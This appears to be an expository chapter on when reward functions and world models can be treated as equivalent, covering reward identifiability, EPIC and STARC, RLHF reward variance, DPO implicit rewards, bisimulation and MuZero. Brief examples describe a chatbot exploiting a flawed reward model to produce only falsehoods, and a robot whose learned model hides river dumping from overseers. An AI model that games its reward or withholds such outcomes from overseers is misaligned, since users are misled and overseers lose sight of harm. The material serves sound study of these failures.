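In practice, learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. Suppose the example also has a path C with a return of 3, and the algorithm never discovers A. With the original rewards, it should choose B, which has a return of 5. If an optimality-preserving change has lowered B's return to 1, it should choose C instead. Data from an optimal policy can't rule out that change.

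Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for fixed environment dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

These three changes clearly preserve the ranking. The reason that only they and their combinations do is geometric. The expected return of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where each transition's weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes it. The sets of weights that policies can produce form a convex shape, meaning that any blend of two of them can also be produced. If two linear functions rank all points of a convex shape the same way, they can differ there only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor corresponds to positive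 scaling, and the changes that add the same constant to every policy's return are exactly the combinations of potential shaping and redistribution.

Together, the table and the theorem show which demonstrations are enough to determine how a reward function ranks policies. A noisily rational policy leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined, so it fixes the ranking of all policies. An optimal policy generally doesn't, because two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. Skalse and Abate prove that such a pair exists unless the environment has just one state and two actions. Expert demonstrations with occasional errors can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, if the errors follow the assumed pattern.

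### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Real algorithms seldom recover exactly the right class, so researchers need to measure how far off they are. Comparing rewards number by number doesn't work. In the example, the rewards for path A's two steps followed by path B's are (0, 10, 5, 0). The equivalent shaped version, (9, 0, 5, 0), is about 13.5 away in straight-line distance. In contrast, (0, 10, 9.5, 0) is only 4.5 away from the original, but it makes B the better path.

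Comparing trained policies is also unreliable. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks C above B. The agent goes to A in either case, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Training an agent also takes a lot of compute, and a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward function.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares reward functions directly. It puts each one into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

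C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the analyst chooses, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, R(s,a,s′) falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s,A,S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. Changes in the potential of s′ cancel in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant shift. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which scale does not affect, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

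Because EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, Gleave and colleagues can bound the *regret*, the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward function, even in an untested environment. The bound requires that the sampled transitions cover those the optimal policies would make. But random draws also include transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward function far outside its training data, where the function is inaccurate.

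Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the dynamics to remove redistribution as well. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances, and one way to compute the standard form is

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some reference policy, and the average is over the next states S′ that action a can actually lead to. This is potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging over next states. The outcome is how much better or worse the action is than following the reference policy.

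For a reference policy that chooses between paths A and B by coin flip, the starting state is worth (9 + 5)/2 = 7. Choosing A is assigned 9 − 7 = 2, choosing B is assigned 5 − 7 = −2, and the later steps are assigned 0 because they involve no choice. The standard form is therefore (2, 0, −2, 0), and the shaped rewards produce the same list. Dividing the list by its Euclidean length gives about (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0), and doubling all the rewards would not change this result. The misleading neighbor (0, 10, 9.5, 0) becomes (−0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). Half the straight-line distance between these normalized lists is 1, the largest value possible. The distance is this large, even though the neighbor's returns of 9 and 9.5 are close, because the two reward functions rank the paths in opposite orders.

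All STARC distances are zero exactly when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order. A small distance guarantees low regret, measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees that some choice based on the wrong reward function has high regret. EPIC provides neither guarantee, because its regret bound scales with the overall size of the rewards, which can be very large even when all policies get nearly the same total reward.

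EPIC has no lower bound on regret because it is meant to compare reward functions across environments. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can guarantee high regret in every environment. For instance, if actions affect neither the next state nor the reward, all policies earn the same, and even opposite reward functions cause no regret. STARC avoids this problem because it is defined for one environment, but EPIC can distinguish reward functions that are equivalent there and may rank policies differently elsewhere.

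To see which distance predicts regret better, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance from a reward function was 0.90 to its shaped copy, 1.26 to a modestly different reward function and 1.71 to its exact opposite. The order was right, but the true distance to the shaped copy is 0, and the estimate of 0.90 could not show that the two were equivalent. Sampling noise makes every difference look larger, so these estimates are better for ranking reward functions than for confirming that two are equivalent.

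### Conditions for safe merging

Reward functions that differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling can be treated as equivalent without loss if the dynamics and discount factor are fixed and the intended use depends only on the ranking of policies.

Redistribution needs fixed dynamics, because the average it preserves depends on the transition probabilities. Potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the optimal policy under any dynamics, but shaping is guaranteed to do so only at the discount factor it was designed for. At γ = 0.4, the original path A returns 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, less than path B's return of 5. The version shaped for γ = 0.9 still gives a reward of 9 on A's first step, so A's return is higher than B's.

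Some uses of a reward function, including training, depend on more than the ranking. Setting the fine for running red lights, in the earlier driving example, requires knowing the scale of the rewards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on every update as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Those estimates influence what the agent tries early in training, even if it ends up with the same policy.

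Developers now also apply shaping to language-model agents that use tools, where the training fits the theorem even less closely. *TACO* (2026) rewards an agent for the change in a score between two points in its work, which has the form of potential shaping with γ = 1. But the training method normalizes rewards across groups of attempts instead of adding the exact term at each step. *TACO* therefore uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward, and does not claim that the whole training process preserves the optimal policy.

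Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiment shows how much shaping can change behavior during training. One of their potentials was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Falling into lava ends the episode, so lava also needed a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a complete episode, the shaping terms had the same total whether the agent died or succeeded, so dying was never optimal. But in the first 500,000 steps of training, with the wider of two fields of view, agents with this potential died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents without shaping. For a robot that learns in the real world, those early deaths would mean physical damage, so the two reward functions would not be interchangeable.

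## When equivalent reward functions lead to different behavior

Potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling preserve the ranking of policies when the environment and discount factor stay fixed. Developers often work outside those conditions. They train a robot in a simulator and then run it in a real building, where its actions have different consequences. They infer rewards from people without knowing how those people plan, and they usually stop training before the policy is optimal. Reward functions that were interchangeable in the original setting can then lead to different behavior.

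### A change in the dynamics

Suppose an AI system controls a valve in a chemical plant. During training, opening the valve leads to a safe outcome or a leak, each with probability one half, and waiting always gives a reward of 0. After a seal wears out, the probability of a leak rises to 90%. Two candidate reward functions value opening the valve as follows:

| | Safe | Leak | Expected reward, 50% leaks | Expected reward, 90% leaks |
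|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| R₂ | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.1 + 0.9 = +0.8 |

R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution under the training dynamics. Under both, opening the valve is worth exactly as much as waiting, so demonstrations from the original plant can't distinguish the two reward functions. Once the seal has worn out, a system that learned R₁ waits, while one that learned R₂ opens the valve because a leak is likely.

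Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can take any size. Let τ₁ be the training dynamics and τ₂ the new dynamics. Take any reward function R₁ and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. Then there is a reward function R₂ that differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁ and satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,S′)] = L(s,a), where S′ follows τ₂(s,a),

for every state s and action a at which τ₁ and τ₂ differ. In other words, training data that can't detect redistribution put no limit on the expected reward of any action whose consequences have changed.

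The proof solves two linear equations for each such action. The average of R₂ under the old probabilities must equal the old average, and its average under the new probabilities must equal L(s,a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because each sums to 1, so a solution always exists. For the valve, let x be the reward for a safe outcome and y the reward for a leak:

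0.5x + 0.5y = 0
0.1x + 0.9y = L

The solution is x = −1.25L and y = 1.25L. If L = 100, the rewards are −125 and +125, and opening the valve is worth 0 in training and 100 after the seal wears out.

A smaller change in the dynamics requires larger rewards for the same effect. If leaks rise only from 50% to 50.1%, the solution is y = 500L. When all rewards lie between −1 and 1, this change shifts the expected reward of opening by at most 0.002. No similar bound applies to the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, every class of reward functions that differ by redistribution contains pairs at the maximum STARC distance from each other.

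Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that takes the robot right, including diagonals, −1 for any that takes it left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. Another could give −1 for straight right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, 1 for straight left, −2 for each leftward diagonal, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to move right has an expected reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second function, which matches the first, and the other directions match too. On a grid with good grip, the robot never moves diagonally, so the first function rewards it for going right and the second for going left.

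These results depend on rewards that can vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, opening the valve has a single reward, and there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes. But assuming this helps only if the assumption is true. The people at the plant care about leaks, yet an algorithm that made this assumption would learn that opening the valve is worth 0 and would keep that value even when the chance of a leak is 90%. Skalse and colleagues note that a modeler can often represent outcomes as extra states instead, but the available data may not cover those states.

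A better remedy, which Skalse and colleagues recommend, is to collect data in several environments. Suppose a noisily rational operator, whose reliability β is known, also works at a second plant where 90% of openings cause leaks. The operator's choices there show that opening is worth 0.8 less than waiting. Together with the equation from the first plant, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0 and 0.1x + 0.9y = −0.8, whose only solution is x = 1 and y = −1. An action with ten possible outcomes would need ten environments with sufficiently different probabilities. If an explosion is impossible in all of them, its reward stays undetermined.

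Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. In the earlier example of paths A and B, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.4 made the original and shaped rewards rank the paths differently. Skalse and Abate show that a tiny change in γ is enough if the potential is large. If path A's middle state has a potential of −1,000 at γ = 0.9, the first step has a reward of −900 and the second a reward of 1,010, so the return is still 9. With the same rewards at γ = 0.89, the return is −900 + 0.89 × 1,010 = −1.1. This puts path A below path B, which returns 5, although path A would return 8.9 without shaping.

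### People whose preferences change with time

Those calculations assume a person discounts by the same factor at every step. Behavioral experiments suggest that people come closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) works out what an observer can learn from such people.

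In one example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for +30. Before either of the first two steps, they can instead go home for a reward of 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

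The same rewards and discounting can therefore lead to three kinds of behavior. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership. Exponential discounting can't explain the naive person's behavior using these rewards, because buying a membership and then going home is always worse than going home at once. An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting might instead infer that the person enjoys owning a gym membership.

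Even exact knowledge of the person's type and how they discount would not be enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of all three types in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated people, behavior determines the reward up to a generalized form of potential shaping. This is enough to predict what the same person would do in the same environment, but generally not to find the best plan for someone with the same rewards who discounts exponentially. In nearly every such environment, each reward function has a counterpart that makes the person behave identically but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present, which is 1/2 for the gym-goer, and even then the problem arises in some environments.

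If an assistant planning for the gym-goer should follow the plan they would endorse in advance, it has to know which features of their behavior come from their rewards and which from their discounting.

### A good plan or a perverse goal

Discounting is only one part of how people turn goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what can be inferred from behavior when the whole process is unknown. It represents a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. Someone who observes the person's complete policy π learns only that p(R) = π.

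An operator who opens the valve when leaks are rare and waits when they are common might want to avoid leaks, as in R₁, and always choose the best action. The same behavior could also come from an operator who wants leaks, as in R₂, and always chooses the worst action for getting them. In general, for any planner p we can define an opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a perfect minimizer of −R acts exactly like a perfect maximizer of R.

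The two explanations predict the same action at every plant. Data from a second environment separated R₁ from R₂ when we knew the planner, but they can't here. Asking the operator doesn't help either if we treat speech as one more action, because an operator who always acts against their own goals would also give the wrong answer. An AI system that accepted the second explanation and pursued R₂ competently would cause leaks.

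Every other reward function fits the behavior too, because the planner might return π whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an AI system follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behavior.

The sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner p and the reward function R. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two sign changes, which add very little to the program's length.

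Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior may even lead to one that nobody would accept. One such explanation combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person did, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its program is only slightly longer than a program for the person's policy. No explanation that reproduces the person's behavior can have a much shorter program, because adding a few instructions would turn it into a program for the policy. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as the strength of each bias in the person's planning. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

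Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the claims about opposite and degenerate explanations hold in any programming language where operations such as negation are short. They conjecture, with qualitative support, that realistic explanations are more complex. The choice of language matters, and they acknowledge that the correct explanation could be a single symbol in some contrived language, but designing that language would require already knowing the correct explanation.

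People infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if behavior and simplicity aren't enough for this, people must share further assumptions about what others want and how rational they are. They suggest that researchers could try to identify these *normative assumptions* and build them into algorithms. Noisy rationality is already an assumption of this kind. It excludes the operator who wants leaks and always fails to cause them, but it also excludes the systematic biases that real people have.

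Skalse and Abate's study of misspecification shows that how accurate such an assumption must be depends on how the learned reward function will be used. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will find a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the person's most frequent action in every state is a best action. It will recover the right ranking of all policies only if the person follows the assumed formula exactly, except that the value of β may be wrong. An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors of either kind.

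The demonstrator's choices also have to differ clearly from chance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of behavior can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose someone chooses between two actions by the noisy formula, with a reward gap of 0.001 and β = 1. They pick the better action 50.025% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.975%, the algorithm infers the opposite preference. Acting on that inference loses only 0.001 of reward per choice here, but an unreliable person with β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1 would produce the same percentages, and the loss would then be 1 per choice. Requiring the learned reward function to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because potential shaping can supply that size without affecting any choice.

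Skalse and Abate describe two attempts to replace simple assumptions with better models of people. Chan and colleagues found that more accurate models of human biases reduce the error in the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function from data in separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties. Both attempts still depend on information about how people plan that their choices alone don't provide.

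### Reward models with the same accuracy

Even a reward function with the right ranking may be of little use if training makes slow progress. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it treats all reward models with the same order as equivalent.

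Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that such models can teach at very different speeds. The speed depends on *reward variance*, which measures how much the scores differ among responses that the chatbot is currently likely to give. Suppose a chatbot gives answers A and B about half the time each, and answer C once in a million attempts. Two reward models both rank C above B and B above A:

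| | A | B | C | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second reward model | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00003 |

Both reward models' scores span the full range from 0 to 1, so the difference isn't one of scale. Policy gradient, the standard training method, raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. B exceeds the average by 0.45 under the first model and by 0.005 under the second, so training initially pushes the chatbot toward B 90 times as strongly under the first. The second model scores C much higher than B, but the chatbot almost never produces C, so that score has little effect early in training.

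Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, they also prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models make training fast and others make it arbitrarily slow.

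To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing high-quality reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. After putting all scores on a common scale, they measured these values:

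| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on own responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on dataset responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and improvement in the true reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was −0.40, but the comparison included a model designed to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship can differ for other sets of models. An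 average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Reward variance also depends on the chatbot in training. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A ranking of reward models by accuracy alone can't show this. For other uses, such as generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score, the order of the scores is enough. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response, however small the gaps between scores.

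### Small average errors and large losses

Comparing reward models by their average error on the training data can also treat models with very different effects as equivalent. Suppose that 99.9% of the responses in the training data are sound and should get a reward of 0.8, while the other 0.1% contain a convincing falsehood and should get 0. One reward model scores the sound responses correctly but gives the falsehoods a score of 1. Another scores every response 0.001 too high. Both have an average error of 0.001. A chatbot that maximizes the second model's score gives sound answers, while one that maximizes the first model's score gives only falsehoods, so its responses should get a reward of 0 instead of 0.8.

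Training causes this loss by changing how often each response occurs. Let D(y) be the frequency of response y in the training data, ε the average error on those data, and π(y) the probability that the trained chatbot gives y. If π(y) is never more than k times D(y), the average error on the chatbot's own responses is at most

Σ π(y) × error(y) = Σ [π(y)/D(y)] × D(y) × error(y) ≤ kε.

The falsehoods rose from 0.1% of responses to 100%, so k = 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. This permits the worst possible error on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small ε is reassuring only if k is also small.

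For this reason, developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior. If the chatbot starts out with the same response frequencies as the training data, the best policy under the standard penalty gives each response a probability proportional to D(y)exp(r(y)/λ), where r is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. With the same reward model and the same training error, falsehoods make up 0.7% of the example chatbot's responses when λ = 0.1 and 96% when λ = 0.02.

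Razin and colleagues saw a similar gap between score and quality. One of the public reward models had the highest reward variance for every language model they tested, and training with it raised its own score the most. Because this reward model was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise to match. In longer runs with learned reward models, the true reward leveled off early and sometimes fell.

### Rewards hidden in a language model

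Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids training a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that human comparisons of two responses to the same prompt can't reveal whether the reward for response y to prompt x is r(x,y) or r(x,y) + f(x), for any function f. The added term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Adding f(x) is a one-step case of potential shaping, with a potential of −f(x) at the prompt and 0 after the response.

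The whole class also shares one best policy under the penalty for departing from a reference model:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), so the policy stays the same. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ ln Z(x).

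The last term depends only on the prompt, so DPO can drop it and the reward stays in the same class. This leaves an implicit reward that anyone can compute from the language model's own probabilities. For example, suppose λ = 1 and the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%. Rewards of 2 and 1 lead to probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. The implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 in both cases.

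This merging is harmless for choosing among responses to one prompt, but it makes rewards impossible to compare between prompts. Suppose a developer wants to send a question to a human whenever even the best available answer is poor. The developer can't do this by setting a threshold on the implicit reward, because the best answer scores 0.38 whether its reward was 2 or 102.

An explicit reward model and an implicit one should agree when comparing responses to the same prompt if both fit the human comparisons perfectly. But in practice they have to score responses that people never compared. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

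*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained from the same six language models, with the same comparisons and training objective. The explicit version computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit version uses the probabilities of the response's tokens (words and word fragments). The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated test responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

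Razin and colleagues trace this to how each model learns. Training an implicit model to prefer a response raises the probability of its particular tokens. A paraphrase uses different tokens, so its reward may stay the same or fall. Training an explicit model tends to raise the scores of responses whose internal representations are similar to the preferred response's, which may include the paraphrase.

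Another experiment tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. The models had to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it couldn't generate a single correct route.

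## World models that merge states

An agent that plans ahead needs both a reward function and a world model, which predicts where each action will lead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" loosely, for everything from learned simulators to video generators. A world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment, but it merges situations that differ only in details it leaves out. The people overseeing the agent may need to know which of those situations occurred.

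### Two ways to empty a tank

Suppose a factory uses a robot to keep a waste tank empty. The tank is either full (*Full*), empty with its last load in the collection truck (*Truck*), or empty with its last load in the river (*River*). The robot gets a reward of 1 for every hour that starts with an empty tank. It can *haul* a full load to the truck, which fails 20% of the time because the truck is late. It can also *dump* the load in the river, which always works, or *wait*. An empty tank refills with probability 0.2 each hour, whatever the robot does.

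| State and action | Reward | Next: Full | Next: Truck | Next: River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, haul | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Full, dump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full, wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck, any action | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| River, any action | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

For decision problems, bisimulation has to match rewards and probabilities as well as actions. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if any two equivalent states s and t satisfy, for every action a,

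R(s,a) = R(t,a), and
P(C|s,a) = P(C|t,a) for every class C,

where P(C|s,a) is the total probability that the next state belongs to C.

Truck and River meet both conditions if we merge them into a class called Empty. Both earn 1, and both lead to Full with probability 0.2 and to Empty with probability 0.8. The definition compares probabilities of reaching classes, not individual states, so it doesn't matter that Truck never leads directly to River.

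The merged model has two states instead of three and gives the same optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, an empty tank is worth about 8.5 to a robot that always dumps and 8.2 to one that always hauls, so the best policy is to dump. The three-state model gives the same values, so the dumping results from the reward function, and merging is harmless for finding the best policy. However, someone who checks the robot's plan in the merged model can learn that the tank will be empty but not where the waste will go.

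### What separates the truck from the river

If the factory subtracts 3 for every hour spent in River, that state earns −2 while Truck still earns 1, so the two no longer merge. With a one-time fine for dumping, they still merge, because the robot pays the fine in the Full state, when it dumps, and both empty states still earn 1 afterward. A fine of 1 is enough to make hauling the better policy, but the robot's model still leaves out the river.

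The factory could instead give the robot an action that samples the river water. This separates Truck from River if the model has to predict the reading or if a later payment depends on it. Otherwise, the states "the sample was clean" and "the sample was polluted" earn the same rewards forever, so a model that only needs to predict rewards merges them too, and Truck and River stay merged.

Changing the actions can also make more states merge. Huang and colleagues, whose driver could ignore lanes when planning with a longer skill, prove that any merging that is valid for a set of skills stays valid for longer skills built by chaining them. They also tested what learned models discard, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. With skills of 20 steps, the planner's state carried about 56 bits, and a separate network could predict the robot's position from it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98,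 where 1 is perfect). With skills of 5 steps and a looser limit on information, the state carried 121 bits, but the position was harder to predict (R² = 0.90). At the same number of bits, states for longer skills held less information about the joints' angles and speeds. Discarding those details suits a planner trying to cross the maze, but an engineer worried about worn joints would need them.

### Merging states that are nearly equivalent

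Even a tiny difference in probability can make two states no longer exactly bisimilar. If the tank refilled with probability 0.2001 after dumping and 0.2 after hauling, Truck and River would no longer be bisimilar. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how this strictness led researchers to bisimulation metrics. These measure the distance between two states as the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted distance between the states that may come next.

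Suppose the factory charges the robot only 0.001 for each hour in River. The distance d between Truck and River then satisfies d = 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.8 × d, because both states persist with probability 0.8, so d is about 0.0036. Rosas proves that the error in an agent's estimate of the best achievable return is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how different the merged states are. If the robot solves its two-state problem perfectly, the bound is 0.0036/0.1 = 0.036, which is tiny compared with a return of about 8. But the bound only covers reward. The distance would still be 0.0036 if the waste killed every fish in the river, because the factory set the price at 0.001.

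In practice, a neural network usually learns which states to merge. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) trains a network whose internal state must predict rewards and the next internal state. This objective does not penalize extra information, so the method also limits how much the state can hold. The limit pushes out irrelevant details, or "distractors", such as the river when a robot is rewarded only for an empty tank.

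*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) concludes that learned bisimulation mainly captures the features that affect the reward. This makes learned bisimulation better suited to a known reward than to a task that may change. In the paper's test in a maze with added random noise, however, it didn't reliably discard irrelevant details. It captured noise that was correlated over time, as a byproduct of learning to predict the next state. Pollution also persists over time, so a learned model might keep some trace of the river by accident, but an overseer couldn't count on it.

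### Value equivalence

Bisimulation asks which states a model can merge. A related approach asks which whole models are interchangeable for planning. Many planning methods evaluate a policy π by starting with a guess v(s) for the value of each state and repeatedly applying the Bellman update

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s,A) + γv(S′)],

where the policy chooses the action A and the model supplies the reward r and the next state S′. With enough repetitions, the guesses converge to the policy's true values.

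Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if both models give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. They argue that a model with limited capacity should get these updates right instead of trying to predict every transition.

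A false model of the factory might be correct except that dumping puts the waste in the truck. If v assigns the same number to Truck and River, this model gives correct updates. But if v is 1 for River and 0 for the other states, the correct update for dumping from Full is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while the false model gives 0. Adding this one function to the set removes the false model from the class.

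The class shrinks because each function adds an equation that the model's probabilities must satisfy. Dumping from Full has three unknown probabilities, p_F, p_T and p_R, of ending in Full, Truck or River, and they sum to 1. A function that is 1 for both empty states and 0 for Full gives p_T + p_R = 1, which leaves the split between Truck and River unknown. The function that is 1 only for River then gives p_R = 1. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones doesn't shrink the class further, because its equation follows from theirs. The policies matter too, because if none of them ever dumps, the equations don't constrain the probabilities for dumping.

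When the rewards are known, Grimm and colleagues prove that the number of free dimensions left in the transition probabilities is at most

|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

for |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, provided that no policy or function is redundant. The factory has three states and three actions, so without any constraints its transition probabilities have 18 free dimensions. Take three policies, one that always hauls, one that always dumps and one that always waits. The bound is then 18 with one function, 9 with two and 0 with three. The true model always passes, so with three functions it is the only one left.

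That would defeat the purpose of ignoring irrelevant details. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that a model give the correct final value for each policy in a chosen set. Many models can satisfy this even when the set includes every possible policy. Any policy that is optimal in one of those models is also optimal in the real environment.

The false model of the factory is one of them. Truck and River have the same value under every policy, so the values don't depend on which of the two states dumping leads to. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a model can assign any dynamics to features that never affect value. For an overseer, the false model can be worse than one that omits the river, because it includes a River state and someone who reads its predictions will conclude that dumping is safe.

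### MuZero on unfamiliar policies

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and the program's own choice of actions. The model never has to predict the next screen. The 2021 paper by Grimm and colleagues shows that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's training loss also minimizes an upper bound on the model's error in proper value equivalence.

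In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close training gets in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. Predictions for short sequences were almost exact, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even when the agent's own policy chose the actions.

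The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate values for the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that gives it the wrong value.

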